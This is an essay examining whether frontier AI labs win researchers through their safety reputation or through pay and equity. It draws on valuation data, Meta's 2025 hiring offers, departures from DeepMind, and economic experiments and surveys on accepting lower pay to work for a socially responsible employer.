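The next table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations, mostly from funding rounds and share sales. The last figure for Anthropic is its valuation at its listing price. A dash means there is no comparable figure for OpenAI.

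| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about $18 billion | about $86 billion |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $300 billion |
| September to October 2025 | $183 billion | $500 billion |
| February to March 2026 | $380 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | – |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | – |

Anthropic's valuation rose nearly sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, while OpenAI's rose less than threefold in the year to March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up. Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gave a higher figure than Fore's $1.35 trillion, probably because the two articles counted different sets of shares.

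Valuations overstate what employees gained, because part of each rise is money that new investors put in. Fortune (2026) reported the $380 billion valuation in February. In May, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which included the new money. If the company issued no other shares in between, the price of each share rose by a factor of:

(965 − 65) / 380 ≈ 2.4

An engineer who joined in February with $1 million of shares would have held about $2.4 million three months later.

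Gains like that give even people with no interest in safety research a reason to join a fast-growing private company, so joining one can't by itself show a preference for safety.

Someone leaving OpenAI can also usually keep the shares they have already earned there. Joining Anthropic then gives them a stake in both companies, which spreads their risk. So even a researcher who thought the two companies had equal prospects had a financial reason to switch.

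This objection applies less to the 2024 moves than to later ones. When Jan Leike and John Schulman joined Anthropic, it was worth perhaps a fifth as much as OpenAI and was far less well known. They may have hoped it would catch up, but few people would have predicted how much its value would rise. By early 2026, a recruit could reasonably expect a large gain.

Share gains also help explain why Google DeepMind has lost people to both companies. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been on the stock market since 2004, so it can't offer shares in a company that is about to list.

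Anthropic's listing should weaken this attraction, since anyone can now buy the shares without working there. If hiring gets harder over the next year while the company's conduct stays the same, shares were probably an important part of its appeal. The same comparison may soon be possible at OpenAI, which said in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing but hadn't decided on the timing, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

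### What Anthropic pays

Anthropic's average employee cost it $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Shares made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion in employee costs, according to the company's filing (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*). The remaining $0.6 billion covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, or roughly $450,000 a year per employee. The company advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for experienced software engineers (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

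These averages include salespeople and office staff, so the best researchers must earn far more. Companies normally record shares at their value on the day of the grant, so the $1.1 billion leaves out most of what employees gained when older grants rose in price.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*, Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab. If that is right, most people who join Anthropic now give up no money, so their choice can't show how much they value anything else about the company. People who chose Anthropic over a higher offer are better evidence.

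### Meta's offers in the summer of 2025

Meta created many such cases when it tried to staff a new "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025. Most of the reported sums came from people with an interest in them:

- Sam Altman said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff bonuses of $100 million, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025). One of three former OpenAI employees whom Meta hired denied receiving such a bonus, Wccftech reported.
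- Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, wrote that Mark Zuckerberg was personally negotiating cash payments of more than $10 million a year (Fortune (2025)). Das's firm owns shares in Anthropic.
- Some packages reportedly reached $300 million over four years, including shares. Meta disputed this figure, according to *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*.
- Kabir mentions one researcher whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left Meta after a year.

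The structure of the offers matters as much as their size. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, Meta paid large sums in cash and compensated recruits for shares they would forfeit by leaving their old employer. This removed a common financial reason to stay. An Anthropic employee who refused still had the prospect of further gains on their shares, but leaving probably would not have meant losing the full value of their unvested shares.

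*Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg's first list of recruits, at the start of July, included seven people from OpenAI, two from DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Later that month, Das published a list of 44 staff at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, which he said came from an anonymous Meta employee. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* gives the proportions in its title. Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market*, an automated count of press reports, covers a much longer period.

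| Count | From OpenAI | From DeepMind | From Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's list, July 2025 (Jackson) | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Leaked list of 44 staff, July 2025 (Neowin) | about 18 | about 9 | – |
| Press reports to August 2025 (*Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*) | up to 10 | at least 2 | at least 2 |
| Press reports, January 2025 to August 2026 (Keenable) | 13 | 13 | at most 3 |

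Keenable found 29 moves to Meta from other frontier labs. Of these, 26 were from OpenAI or DeepMind, so at most three were from Anthropic.

Amodei has said that Anthropic kept its staff better than its rivals did, even allowing for its size. If Anthropic grew steadily between the end of 2024 and September 2026, it had about 1,600 employees in July 2025. OpenAI had roughly 3,000 and DeepMind perhaps 6,000. Based on these figures and Keenable's count of its hires, Meta took about 4.3 people for every 1,000 at OpenAI, 2.2 at DeepMind and at most 1.9 at Anthropic.

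Amodei was probably right, but OpenAI looks like the exception, since Anthropic and DeepMind lost people at similar rates. SignalFire's retention figures show the same pattern. DeepMind seems either to have had something that protected it from Meta nearly as well as whatever protected Anthropic, or to have kept its staff through the long non-compete clauses that some of them had signed.

The numbers are also very small. If Anthropic's employees had been exactly as likely to leave as OpenAI's, Zuckerberg's first list would have included three or four of them on average, but chance alone would have reduced that to one or none about one time in nine. The one Anthropic employee on the list, Joel Pobar, was returning to Meta, where he had worked for more than a decade, according to The Decoder, so he may have been unusually easy to recruit.

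Nobody outside Meta knows how many offers it made at each lab. Suppose 10 of the 60 people it approached at OpenAI accepted, and one of the six it approached at Anthropic. The two groups would have been equally willing to go, although OpenAI lost ten times as many people. Amodei said Meta's failure at Anthropic was "not for lack of trying", but he gave no figures.

### What a refusal shows

Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He explained that Anthropic assigns each recruit to a level and pays everyone at that level by the same rules. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports his argument that a person shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg's dart happened to hit their name. Amodei called the episode "a unifying moment for the company".

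His policy makes the refusals more informative, because people who stayed didn't get a secret pay rise in return. Suppose that a researcher earned $2 million a year at Anthropic and turned down $100 million from Meta, spread over four years. Suppose also that they expected to gain $8 million a year more from shares by staying. They then gave up 25 − 2 − 8 = $15 million a year, so everything else about Anthropic must have been worth at least that much more to them than everything else about Meta. (The pay and share gains are invented.)

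Some people clearly valued something more than the cash, but it may not have been safety. When Amodei discussed the refusals on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025, he credited "true belief in the mission and belief in the upside of the equity". He could have mentioned only the mission, as he did elsewhere that summer, so the fact that he added the shares is fairly good evidence that they mattered.

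The timing supports him. *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic's last completed funding round had valued it at $61.5 billion, but that by the end of July it was close to a deal at $170 billion. Employees who followed the news knew that their shares were about to be worth nearly three times as much. Between that deal and the listing, the company's value rose by a further factor of almost nine. If new shares reduced the gain per share to sixfold, someone with $17 million of shares in August 2025 had about $100 million by November 2026.

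But few people had that much, and they would have kept part of it even if they had left. Even counting later share gains, most employees who turned down an offer near $100 million would probably have been richer at Meta. Share gains better explain why people refused Meta's smaller offers.

Researchers at other labs also turned Meta down. Das said that several had refused Zuckerberg in order to work at OpenAI or Anthropic, and Altman claimed that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. OpenAI had lost much of its standing on safety the year before, so its employees must have had some other reason to refuse. They may have disliked Meta. Reuters noted that Meta had recently lost senior staff and that its Llama 4 model had been poorly received, and an ambitious researcher might not have wanted to spend four years trying to catch up.

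Pay also matters less to people who are already rich. Someone with $20 million can already buy almost anything they want, and may turn down another $100 million because they like their team. Decoder's *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*, a podcast episode from February 2026, makes the general case that the best researchers now choose employers for reasons other than pay. If so, safety could strongly influence their decisions, but so could status, friendships or an interesting project.

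The people who later left Meta show little sign of having left for safety reasons. Keenable counted 18, of whom six went to Thinking Machines, five to OpenAI, four to xAI and three to Anthropic. More of them chose xAI, which had released Grok 4 without safety documentation, than Anthropic. But they had all been willing to work at Meta, so they may have cared less about safety than the people who turned Meta down.

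### Anthropic's doubts about its own recruits

Amodei's worry about recruits who come for the money became public in August 2026, a year after he had praised his employees for turning Meta down. People online mostly made fun of him, and The Next Web quoted one widely shared reply, "Breaking: people work for money." Only one anonymous source reported the worry, but a company would not want to advertise it. If Amodei had believed that the mission still attracted nearly everyone, he would have had little to worry about.

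Anthropic's culture interview, which includes a question about the shares going to zero, is partly an attempt to deal with this problem. Two former employees told Mills that the question wasn't part of the process in their time, but posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025. That would fit with Anthropic becoming more worried about motives as its shares rose. But the questions aren't fully scripted, and some candidates remembered a milder version about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced.

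The question probably doesn't detect people who want the money very well, because the right answer is obvious and easy to give. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would be unhappy if the shares became worthless, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. A greedier candidate who had read the post would know to say something else. In the worst case, interviewers reject honest people with mixed motives and accept polished ones who care only about money.

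A choice that costs recruits money would reveal more about their motives. For example, Anthropic could offer each recruit either $1 million of shares or $600,000 of shares plus a $400,000 donation to safety research outside the company. Nobody who came only for the money would pick the donation. But the test would still miss many committed people, who would take the full $1 million because they have families to support or would rather choose their own charity.

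Anthropic gives investors a different impression in its prospectus. After a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Candidates have to sound comfortable with losing everything, but the prospectus makes that seem unlikely, so a recruit who reads it has less reason to think the interview question describes a real possibility. The interview and the prospectus may each give a fair account of part of the company.

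Recruits' motives could also affect what Anthropic does. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders will receive a special class of shares with voting rights on limited matters. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the independent trust that helps govern the company. Employees with fortunes in Anthropic's shares might oppose an expensive safety measure, and the company might then have to do less on safety to please them.

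Money isn't the only motive. The State of AI, an industry publication, reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, though earlier reports were less definite about his reason. He worked on capabilities and resigned two months before the listing. He probably gave up shares he hadn't yet earned by leaving then, and someone who had come only for the money would have waited.

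### Why people left DeepMind

Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan why they thought people had recently left the lab. They mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed, frustration about Google's position in the AI race, and falling morale. Five people are a small sample, and three of them hadn't left. But Nolan reported no concerns about safety, and the five had no obvious reason to hide any.

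Some longer-serving employees also felt that their jobs had changed. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Nolan also cites a Financial Times report that most of the AlphaFold2 paper's original authors had been moved to other work within about a year, some to Gemini-related projects.

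DeepMind also made it harder to publish research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a tougher internal review and a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that the company considered strategically sensitive. Researchers said it had become harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or gave away valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions, but they observed only that the rules and the losses came at about the same time.

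Research freedom can't be much of a reason for capability researchers to choose Anthropic. Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that his company divides up sensitive information so that employees know only what they need to. Someone who wants to publish a new training method would probably have no more freedom there than at Google. A university or a new company would suit them better, and several of DeepMind's best-known researchers have started companies. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded one that was soon worth $5.1 billion. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found another.

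The difference in freedom to publish is larger for people who study the flaws of AI models. Anthropic says that safety research should be public, and Nicholas Carlini left DeepMind for Anthropic partly because he wanted to publish that kind of work.

Lack of computing power is a poor explanation for DeepMind's loss of staff, because Google has as much of it as almost anyone. DeepMind's models may have been a bigger problem, since they often ranked outside the top five in public comparisons in June 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*). Employees told Kahn that the culture was bureaucratic and very averse to risk.

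The two most famous people to leave that month, John Jumper and Noam Shazeer, were not safety researchers, and neither said publicly why he left. Kahn doubted that money was the main reason. Shazeer had reportedly already made hundreds of millions of dollars when Google licensed his start-up's technology in 2024, and Jumper, whom Kahn had interviewed several times, didn't seem mainly interested in money. Kahn thought Jumper must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, which was planning to do more in biology.

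Shazeer may even be someone whom caution drives away. He first left Google in 2021 because it was slow to release the chatbot he had helped build. A lab that advertised its willingness to delay models for safety might have put him off, and in 2026 he chose OpenAI.

Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, followed him to Anthropic soon afterwards, as loyalty to colleagues would predict. Keenable found seven reported moves from DeepMind to Anthropic and named five of the people: three from the AlphaFold group, Carlini, and Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability. So at least one DeepMind safety researcher went to Anthropic, although the list of named moves given earlier included no one from DeepMind. Most of the well-known people who left the lab did not work on safety.

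### What safety researchers want as scientists

Labs that take safety seriously tend to offer a strong safety team, permission to publish and computing power for experiments, so these attractions are harder to separate from a lab's safety reputation than pay and shares, which appeal to everyone.

Computing power alone can be worth more than a salary. Suppose a team of ten researchers uses 1,000 AI chips around the clock, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. This costs about $17.5 million a year, or $1.75 million per researcher, compared with an average cost of $1.28 million per Anthropic employee. Researchers can't pay for this themselves, so a researcher who moves to get it may have no view about which company is more ethical.

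Moves made for a team, chips or time to write papers support the talent motive in one respect, because a safety budget pays for these things. If OpenAI had given the superalignment team the computing power it promised, some of the members might have stayed. A lab that wants to keep people like them has a reason to spend more on safety research, whether they care about the lab's conduct or only about their own experiments.

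But this reason applies only to a lab that already wants safety researchers, just as a university would buy a telescope to attract astronomers only if it already wanted astronomers. Attracting talent is a separate explanation for the safety budget only if the spending also attracts other people. Capability researchers gain nothing from the safety team's chips and may even lose out, since the lab could have given those chips to them.

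The benefit could spread in two ways. Some safety researchers are also very good at making models more capable, as Schulman was, so a lab might fund their preferred research in return for help with its other work. A safety team might also convince other staff that the company is responsible. Only the second depends on the lab's safety reputation, and the accounts of people who left DeepMind don't support it.

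A lab's reputation can matter even to a safety researcher who wants only resources. Candidates can't check whether a lab will keep its promises about computing power two years from now, so they have to judge by how it has treated similar people. Amodei told Cheeky Pint that Anthropic had a reputation for making fewer promises and keeping them. OpenAI's failure to give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised would give even a candidate who thought its models were safe a reason to doubt its next offer. OpenAI would then have to spend more, or give firmer guarantees, to hire that person.

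To separate the effect of a lab's conduct from that of its resources, we can look at people who had to choose between the two. Daniel Kokotajlo and Rosie Campbell left OpenAI for non-profits, which have far less computing power than any frontier lab, so resources can't have been their main concern. Dylan Scandinaro left a lab with a better safety reputation than OpenAI's for a senior post at OpenAI, where he could expect authority and resources.

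Meta's laboratory also has money and chips but little reputation for safety, and it still found safety staff. At least six researchers left Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, to join Meta's safety and evaluations team in 2025, according to Briefly's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team*. But Meta had just bought nearly half of Scale and hired its chief executive, so these researchers were following their old boss to a company that already part-owned their employer. If Meta had hired a safety team away from Anthropic, that would be much stronger evidence that resources matter more than reputation.

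## Surveys and experiments on accepting less pay for a responsible employer

Few researchers have had to choose between a lab's conduct and its resources, and those who did were also choosing between different colleagues, cities and bosses. An experimenter can hold these other factors constant. Suppose an experimenter describes the same job at the same pay to 1,000 job seekers, and tells a random 500 of them that the employer does some good in the world. The two groups will be similar on average in talent, wealth and ideals, so if noticeably more of the informed group apply, or if they ask for less money, the information is almost certainly the reason. Moves between labs can't isolate this effect, because recruits hear about Anthropic's safety work and the value of its shares at about the same time.

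Economists and management researchers have run several experiments on whether people will accept less pay to work for a responsible employer, though not at AI labs. The employer's good conduct was usually giving to charity or caring for the environment, which companies call corporate social responsibility.

### Telling applicants about charity

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited people on two websites for freelance work without telling them they were in an experiment. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do tiny tasks for a few cents, she offered American workers a one-minute job interpreting an image. Some first read about the employer's donations to charity. Each worker then marked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept. The system picked a payment at random, and only people who had agreed to that amount could do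 the job, so anyone who overstated the lowest payment they would accept risked losing the work.

The 92 workers who read no message about charity asked for 15.8 cents on average, and the 342 who read one asked for 14.0 cents, or 11% less. The average result is weak, since chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Nearly all of the effect came from workers with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than others did, but most of that difference disappeared among those who read it. This suggests that a responsible reputation could help labs attract the best people, for whom they compete hardest, but only about 23 of the workers who got no message had perfect ratings.

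Burbano's second experiment was on Elance, a site for larger jobs. A real start-up asked for bids on data entry and told some applicants that it wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Those applicants bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 bid by the others. Only 79 people took part, and a few very high bids widened the gap. Using a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of such bids, Burbano estimated a difference of 33%, with weaker statistical support. Of the applicants who got no message, 46% lived in the United States, compared with 26% of the others, but the effect remained after she adjusted for this. The message also promised excellent service to customers, so social responsibility may not explain the whole effect.

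Hedblom, Hickman and List set up their own data-entry company for a larger experiment, reported in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). In autumn 2016 they advertised in 12 American cities and sent job descriptions to 1,103 people who replied. The descriptions offered either $11 or $15 an hour. About half included four extra sentences explaining that some clients were charities and that the company charged those charities only what the work cost.

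| Hourly pay | Applied without the extra sentences | Applied with them |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The sentences raised the application rate by 8.4 percentage points on average, and the extra $4 an hour raised it by 11 points. By this measure, the sentences were worth about $3 an hour, which is a lot for a job that paid $11. Hedblom and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 8.0 to 8.7 points for the sentences' effect, which is far too narrow for a sample of this size. A standard calculation from their group sizes gives about 3.6 to 13.2 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be less than half as large as they reported.

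The researchers hired 170 of the applicants. Those recruited with the extra sentences took about 15% less time over each item and were slightly more accurate. The researchers estimated that a company with at least 411 such workers could recover the cost of a $1 million programme of good works, or about $2,400 per worker per year, through better recruits alone. The talent motive follows the same commercial logic.

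### Who responds

The best evidence on which workers care about working for a responsible employer comes from a study in Brazil, *Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024). From September to November 2022, 1,206 job seekers invited by Catho, a large job-matching site, each rated 20 invented job advertisements on a scale from 1 to 7. The advertisements varied at random in pay, benefits and statements about the employer's environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Participants knew that the jobs were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly because Catho promised to use their ratings to find them real vacancies. The response rate is unknown because Catho didn't share how many people it invited.

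A positive ESG statement or certificate raised interest as much as an extra 426 reais a month, about 10% of the participants' average pay. It was about 60% as attractive as being able to work from home. The average hides large differences between groups, as these gains in the rating show:

| Division | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| College degree / no degree | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| White / non-white | 0.12 | 0.04 |
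| Liberal or moderate / conservative | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The gains in the right-hand column are too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate model of the labour market, Colonnelli and colleagues estimated that ESG was worth about 16% of pay to skilled workers and just over 1% to unskilled ones. *ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, compares ESG with 17 other benefits. It reports that ESG divided people the most, while most of the other benefits appealed about equally to every group.

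Frontier researchers are very highly educated, so they might respond more than the average worker. Environmental practices clearly raised interest, but statements about governance, such as whistleblower protection, had no clear effect on average. Governance is probably the closest thing in the study to a lab's safety record. *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* (Rauter, 2025), a summary by one of the team, adds that highly educated people valued governance more than others did.

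Outside certification had almost twice the effect of an employer's own description of its practices. If AI researchers respond similarly, a lab would gain more from letting independent auditors confirm its safety record than from publishing another statement of principles.

The experiments point to different reasons why people respond. Burbano found that workers who took the employer's charity as a sign of good treatment asked for less money, while those who said it made them feel good did not ask for much less. In Brazil, 92% of the classifiable answers were about shared values rather than better pay or conditions. Burbano's explanation would apply even to an AI researcher who wanted only computing power, since that researcher could also take a lab's reputation as a sign of good treatment.

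### When good conduct backfires

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the company introduced a socially responsible programme. They attribute this to "moral licensing", the idea that people who have done something good feel entitled to do something bad. The result is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment by Hedblom and colleagues, including List, in which workers became faster on days when the company reminded them of its charitable clients. The effect of such messages on existing employees evidently depends on details that nobody has identified.

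Cassar and Meier, in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, argue from an experiment that charitable incentives can backfire when workers think the company is using them to make money. Similarly, a lab's safety research might stop attracting staff if they found out that the lab funded it mainly to attract them. Amodei's public statements about recruitment carry some of this risk.

### Evidence from job offers and payrolls

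Experiments usually involve small, short jobs. Studies of real careers involve larger sums, but they have to account for the fact that good workers tend to get both higher pay and better conditions. Suppose a brilliant scientist can earn $150,000 in a job that allows publishing or $170,000 in one that doesn't, while an average scientist can earn $90,000 or $100,000. If the brilliant scientist takes the job that allows publishing and the average scientist takes the one that doesn't, the job with publishing will pay $50,000 more, even though each scientist would earn less by choosing it.

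Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the multiple job offers that individual biologists received as they finished postdoctoral posts. Offers that gave more opportunity to do science paid less, but this pattern appeared only when he compared each person's offers with one another. For AI labs, a similar collection of competing offers would be far more informative than average salaries.

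Scientists also differ widely in how much pay they would give up to be free to publish. *The Price of Silence* draws on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists about the extra pay they would need to take an industry job that restricted publishing. Some would have taken the job for no extra pay. More capable scientists wanted a larger increase, as did those who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge rather than their careers. DeepMind may therefore have lost some of its most idealistic researchers because of its limits on publishing, while others may hardly have minded.

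The largest payroll study, *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026), is about the environment and uses records of Sweden's entire private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. It compares pay in the top fifth of 95 industries, as rated for environmental sustainability by 300 people online, with pay elsewhere. The main analysis covers men, because military enlistment tests provided detailed measures of their abilities.

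Krueger and colleagues found that workers in the most sustainable industries earned about 8% less than similar workers in the same occupations. The gap was about 5% among people who moved between more and less sustainable industries. The researchers tested whether shorter hours or better career prospects could explain the gap and found little sign that either did. But workers weren't assigned to industries at random, so some other attraction could still be responsible.

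Two of their other results are more relevant to AI labs. The gap shrinks as pay rises, from 16.3% among the lowest earners (the 5th percentile) to 3.3% among very high earners (the 95th). Companies also paid their staff 1.5% to 1.9% more in years when bad news damaged their environmental, social or governance reputation. A company with a worse reputation may have to pay more to keep people, as the talent motive predicts. But the increase could also be overtime or bonuses for dealing with the crisis, and it is modest given how serious some of the scandals were.

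Seth Carnahan, David Kryscynski and Daniel Olson measured loyalty by turnover rather than pay. They studied how often American lawyers left their firms before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led many people to reconsider what they wanted from work. They concluded that a firm's socially responsible work did more to keep lawyers when they were looking for meaning. A frightening advance in AI could have a similar effect on researchers. However, it might also persuade them to leave the industry, whereas few lawyers would have seen leaving the law as the obvious response to terrorism.

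### What AI researchers have told surveys

Surveys of AI researchers have large samples but ask different questions. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported the views of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They ran the survey in autumn 2019, before Anthropic existed, and 17% of the people they contacted replied. The respondents had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, but little trust in Facebook, now Meta. So these researchers trusted some companies more than others, which is one of the things the talent motive requires.

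*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey from the autumn of 2023 that 2,778 published AI researchers answered, a response rate of about 15%. About 70% thought that AI safety research should be a higher priority than it was. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply to either survey. Even if the samples are representative, these answers, like signatures on an open letter, don't show what anyone would give up to work for a responsible employer.

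Job destinations are a better guide to behaviour. MATS is a programme that trains people for AI safety research by pairing them with experienced mentors. In 2025 Ryan Kidd, one of its leaders, looked up the public profiles of people who had finished before that year and found current information for 242 out of 292. About 80% of those he found were working on AI safety. They were employed as follows:

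| Employer of those working on AI safety | Share |
|---|---|
| Non-profit organisation | 34% |
| Company | 27% |
| Independent research | 18% |
| University | 15% |
| Government | 6% |

The company figure is about 52 people, roughly a fifth of everyone he found, and includes start-ups as well as frontier labs. Most of these graduates therefore did safety work outside the labs, presumably often for much less money. Some may have wanted to join a lab but failed to get an offer. The figures also don't show how many chose Anthropic over OpenAI or DeepMind. Everyone counted had already chosen a safety programme, so the figures provide no evidence about capability researchers.

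### How far the results carry over

The experiments make it plausible that a good reputation helps employers recruit and can be worth several per cent of pay. Applying that figure to a frontier lab is much harder. Anthropic's average employee costs about $1.28 million a year. A 10% discount would be $128,000, and the 3.3% found among high earners in Sweden would be about $42,000. Either amount would be easy to miss beside the gains recruits expect on their shares.

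It's unclear whether top researchers would respond more or less than ordinary workers. Burbano's best performers responded most, as did educated job seekers in Brazil, yet the pay gap in Sweden was smallest at the top. These findings needn't conflict, because the experiments measure what people want, while payrolls show how little employers can pay them. A very able engineer may care a lot about the environment and still have enough bargaining power to get full pay from a green company. If AI researchers are in the same position, a safety reputation would mainly help a lab recruit them rather than pay them less, which is consistent with Anthropic's high pay.

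Wealth probably affects people's willingness to accept less pay for a responsible employer less than one might expect. In Sweden, the pay gap was largest among the poorest fifth of workers, at 9.3%. That pattern disappeared when Krueger and colleagues compared the same workers over time, so it isn't strong evidence that poorer people care more about working for a responsible employer. It does give some reason to doubt that frontier researchers will give up more pay because they are rich.

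The biggest difference is in what the employer does. A data-entry company that helps charities offers harmless work and also does some good. Many safety researchers see a frontier lab's main work as the danger and its safety programme as an attempt to limit the harm. To them, a safety budget may look more like an oil company's spending on preventing spills than a donation to charity, and it could make the job tolerable but not admirable.

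Jobs that people consider immoral may be a closer comparison. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found that such jobs tend to pay a premium and to attract the people who mind the immorality least. A lab with a bad safety reputation might therefore be able to fill its posts without needing to improve, by paying somewhat more and hiring researchers who don't worry about AI risk.

Ferreira and Nikolowa (2025), in *Polarization, purpose and profit*, reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model of companies that compete for workers with different values. In the model, companies earn more by catering to workers with extreme preferences, so they become less alike. In AI, one lab might recruit people who care intensely about safety while another recruits people who are impatient with caution. That is nearly the opposite of Amodei's "race to the top". Which outcome occurs depends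 partly on how many capability researchers care about safety, because a rival loses less by ignoring a small group than a large one.

### A survey that would ask the right question

There seems to be no published survey that has asked AI researchers to choose between higher pay and a lab with a better safety record. One would be fairly easy to design. Each participant would see perhaps 12 pairs of job offers from unnamed labs and choose the first, the second or neither. The "neither" option is important because some researchers who worry about safety would rather leave the industry. The offers would vary at random in these features:

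| Feature | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| Yearly pay, in cash | 70%, 100%, 130% or 200% of the participant's current pay |
| Safety conduct | Auditors found that the lab kept its safety commitments, or that it broke one |
| Safety research | 2% or 10% of the lab's computing power |
| Participant's own computing power | Same as now, or three times as much |
| Publishing | Free, or subject to approval |
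| Colleagues | Strangers, or two people the participant has enjoyed working with |

All pay would be in cash so that participants didn't have to guess about share prices. Safety conduct, the safety research budget and the participant's own computing power would vary separately, because real labs tend to offer them together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. If participants cared about conduct but not the research budget, a lab could attract them by keeping its promises, without funding more research.

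A standard way to analyse the answers is to suppose that the appeal of an offer is:

appeal = b × pay + c × good conduct + the other features

Pay is in millions of dollars a year, and good conduct is 1 if the lab kept its commitments and 0 if it broke one. The ratio c / b is the pay that a typical participant would give up for good conduct, and it estimates S in the model from the first section. If the answers gave b = 2 and c = 0.6, good conduct would be worth $0.3 million a year. If the two offers were otherwise equal, about 65% of those who picked one of them would choose the lab that kept its commitments.

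An average of $0.3 million could mean that everyone would give up about that much, or that one researcher in ten would give up $3 million and the rest nothing. In the second case, a lab's safety reputation would matter to only a few researchers. The survey should therefore report the spread of answers, with separate results for safety and capability researchers.

Participants give up nothing in a hypothetical choice, so they may overstate their principles. The Brazilian team's solution would help, with a recruitment agency promising to use the answers when it suggested real jobs. The survey could also tell half of the participants that the lab had described its safety research internally as a recruiting tool. If that made the lab less attractive to them, Cassar and Meier's warning would apply to AI researchers too.

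Getting enough replies would be the main difficulty. If 65% of safety researchers and 55% of capability researchers preferred the lab with better conduct at equal pay, a survey with one question per person would need about 370 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. At a 17% response rate, researchers would have to invite about 2,200 safety researchers, which may be more than the frontier labs employ in total. Asking each person 12 questions would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than a factor of 12, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.
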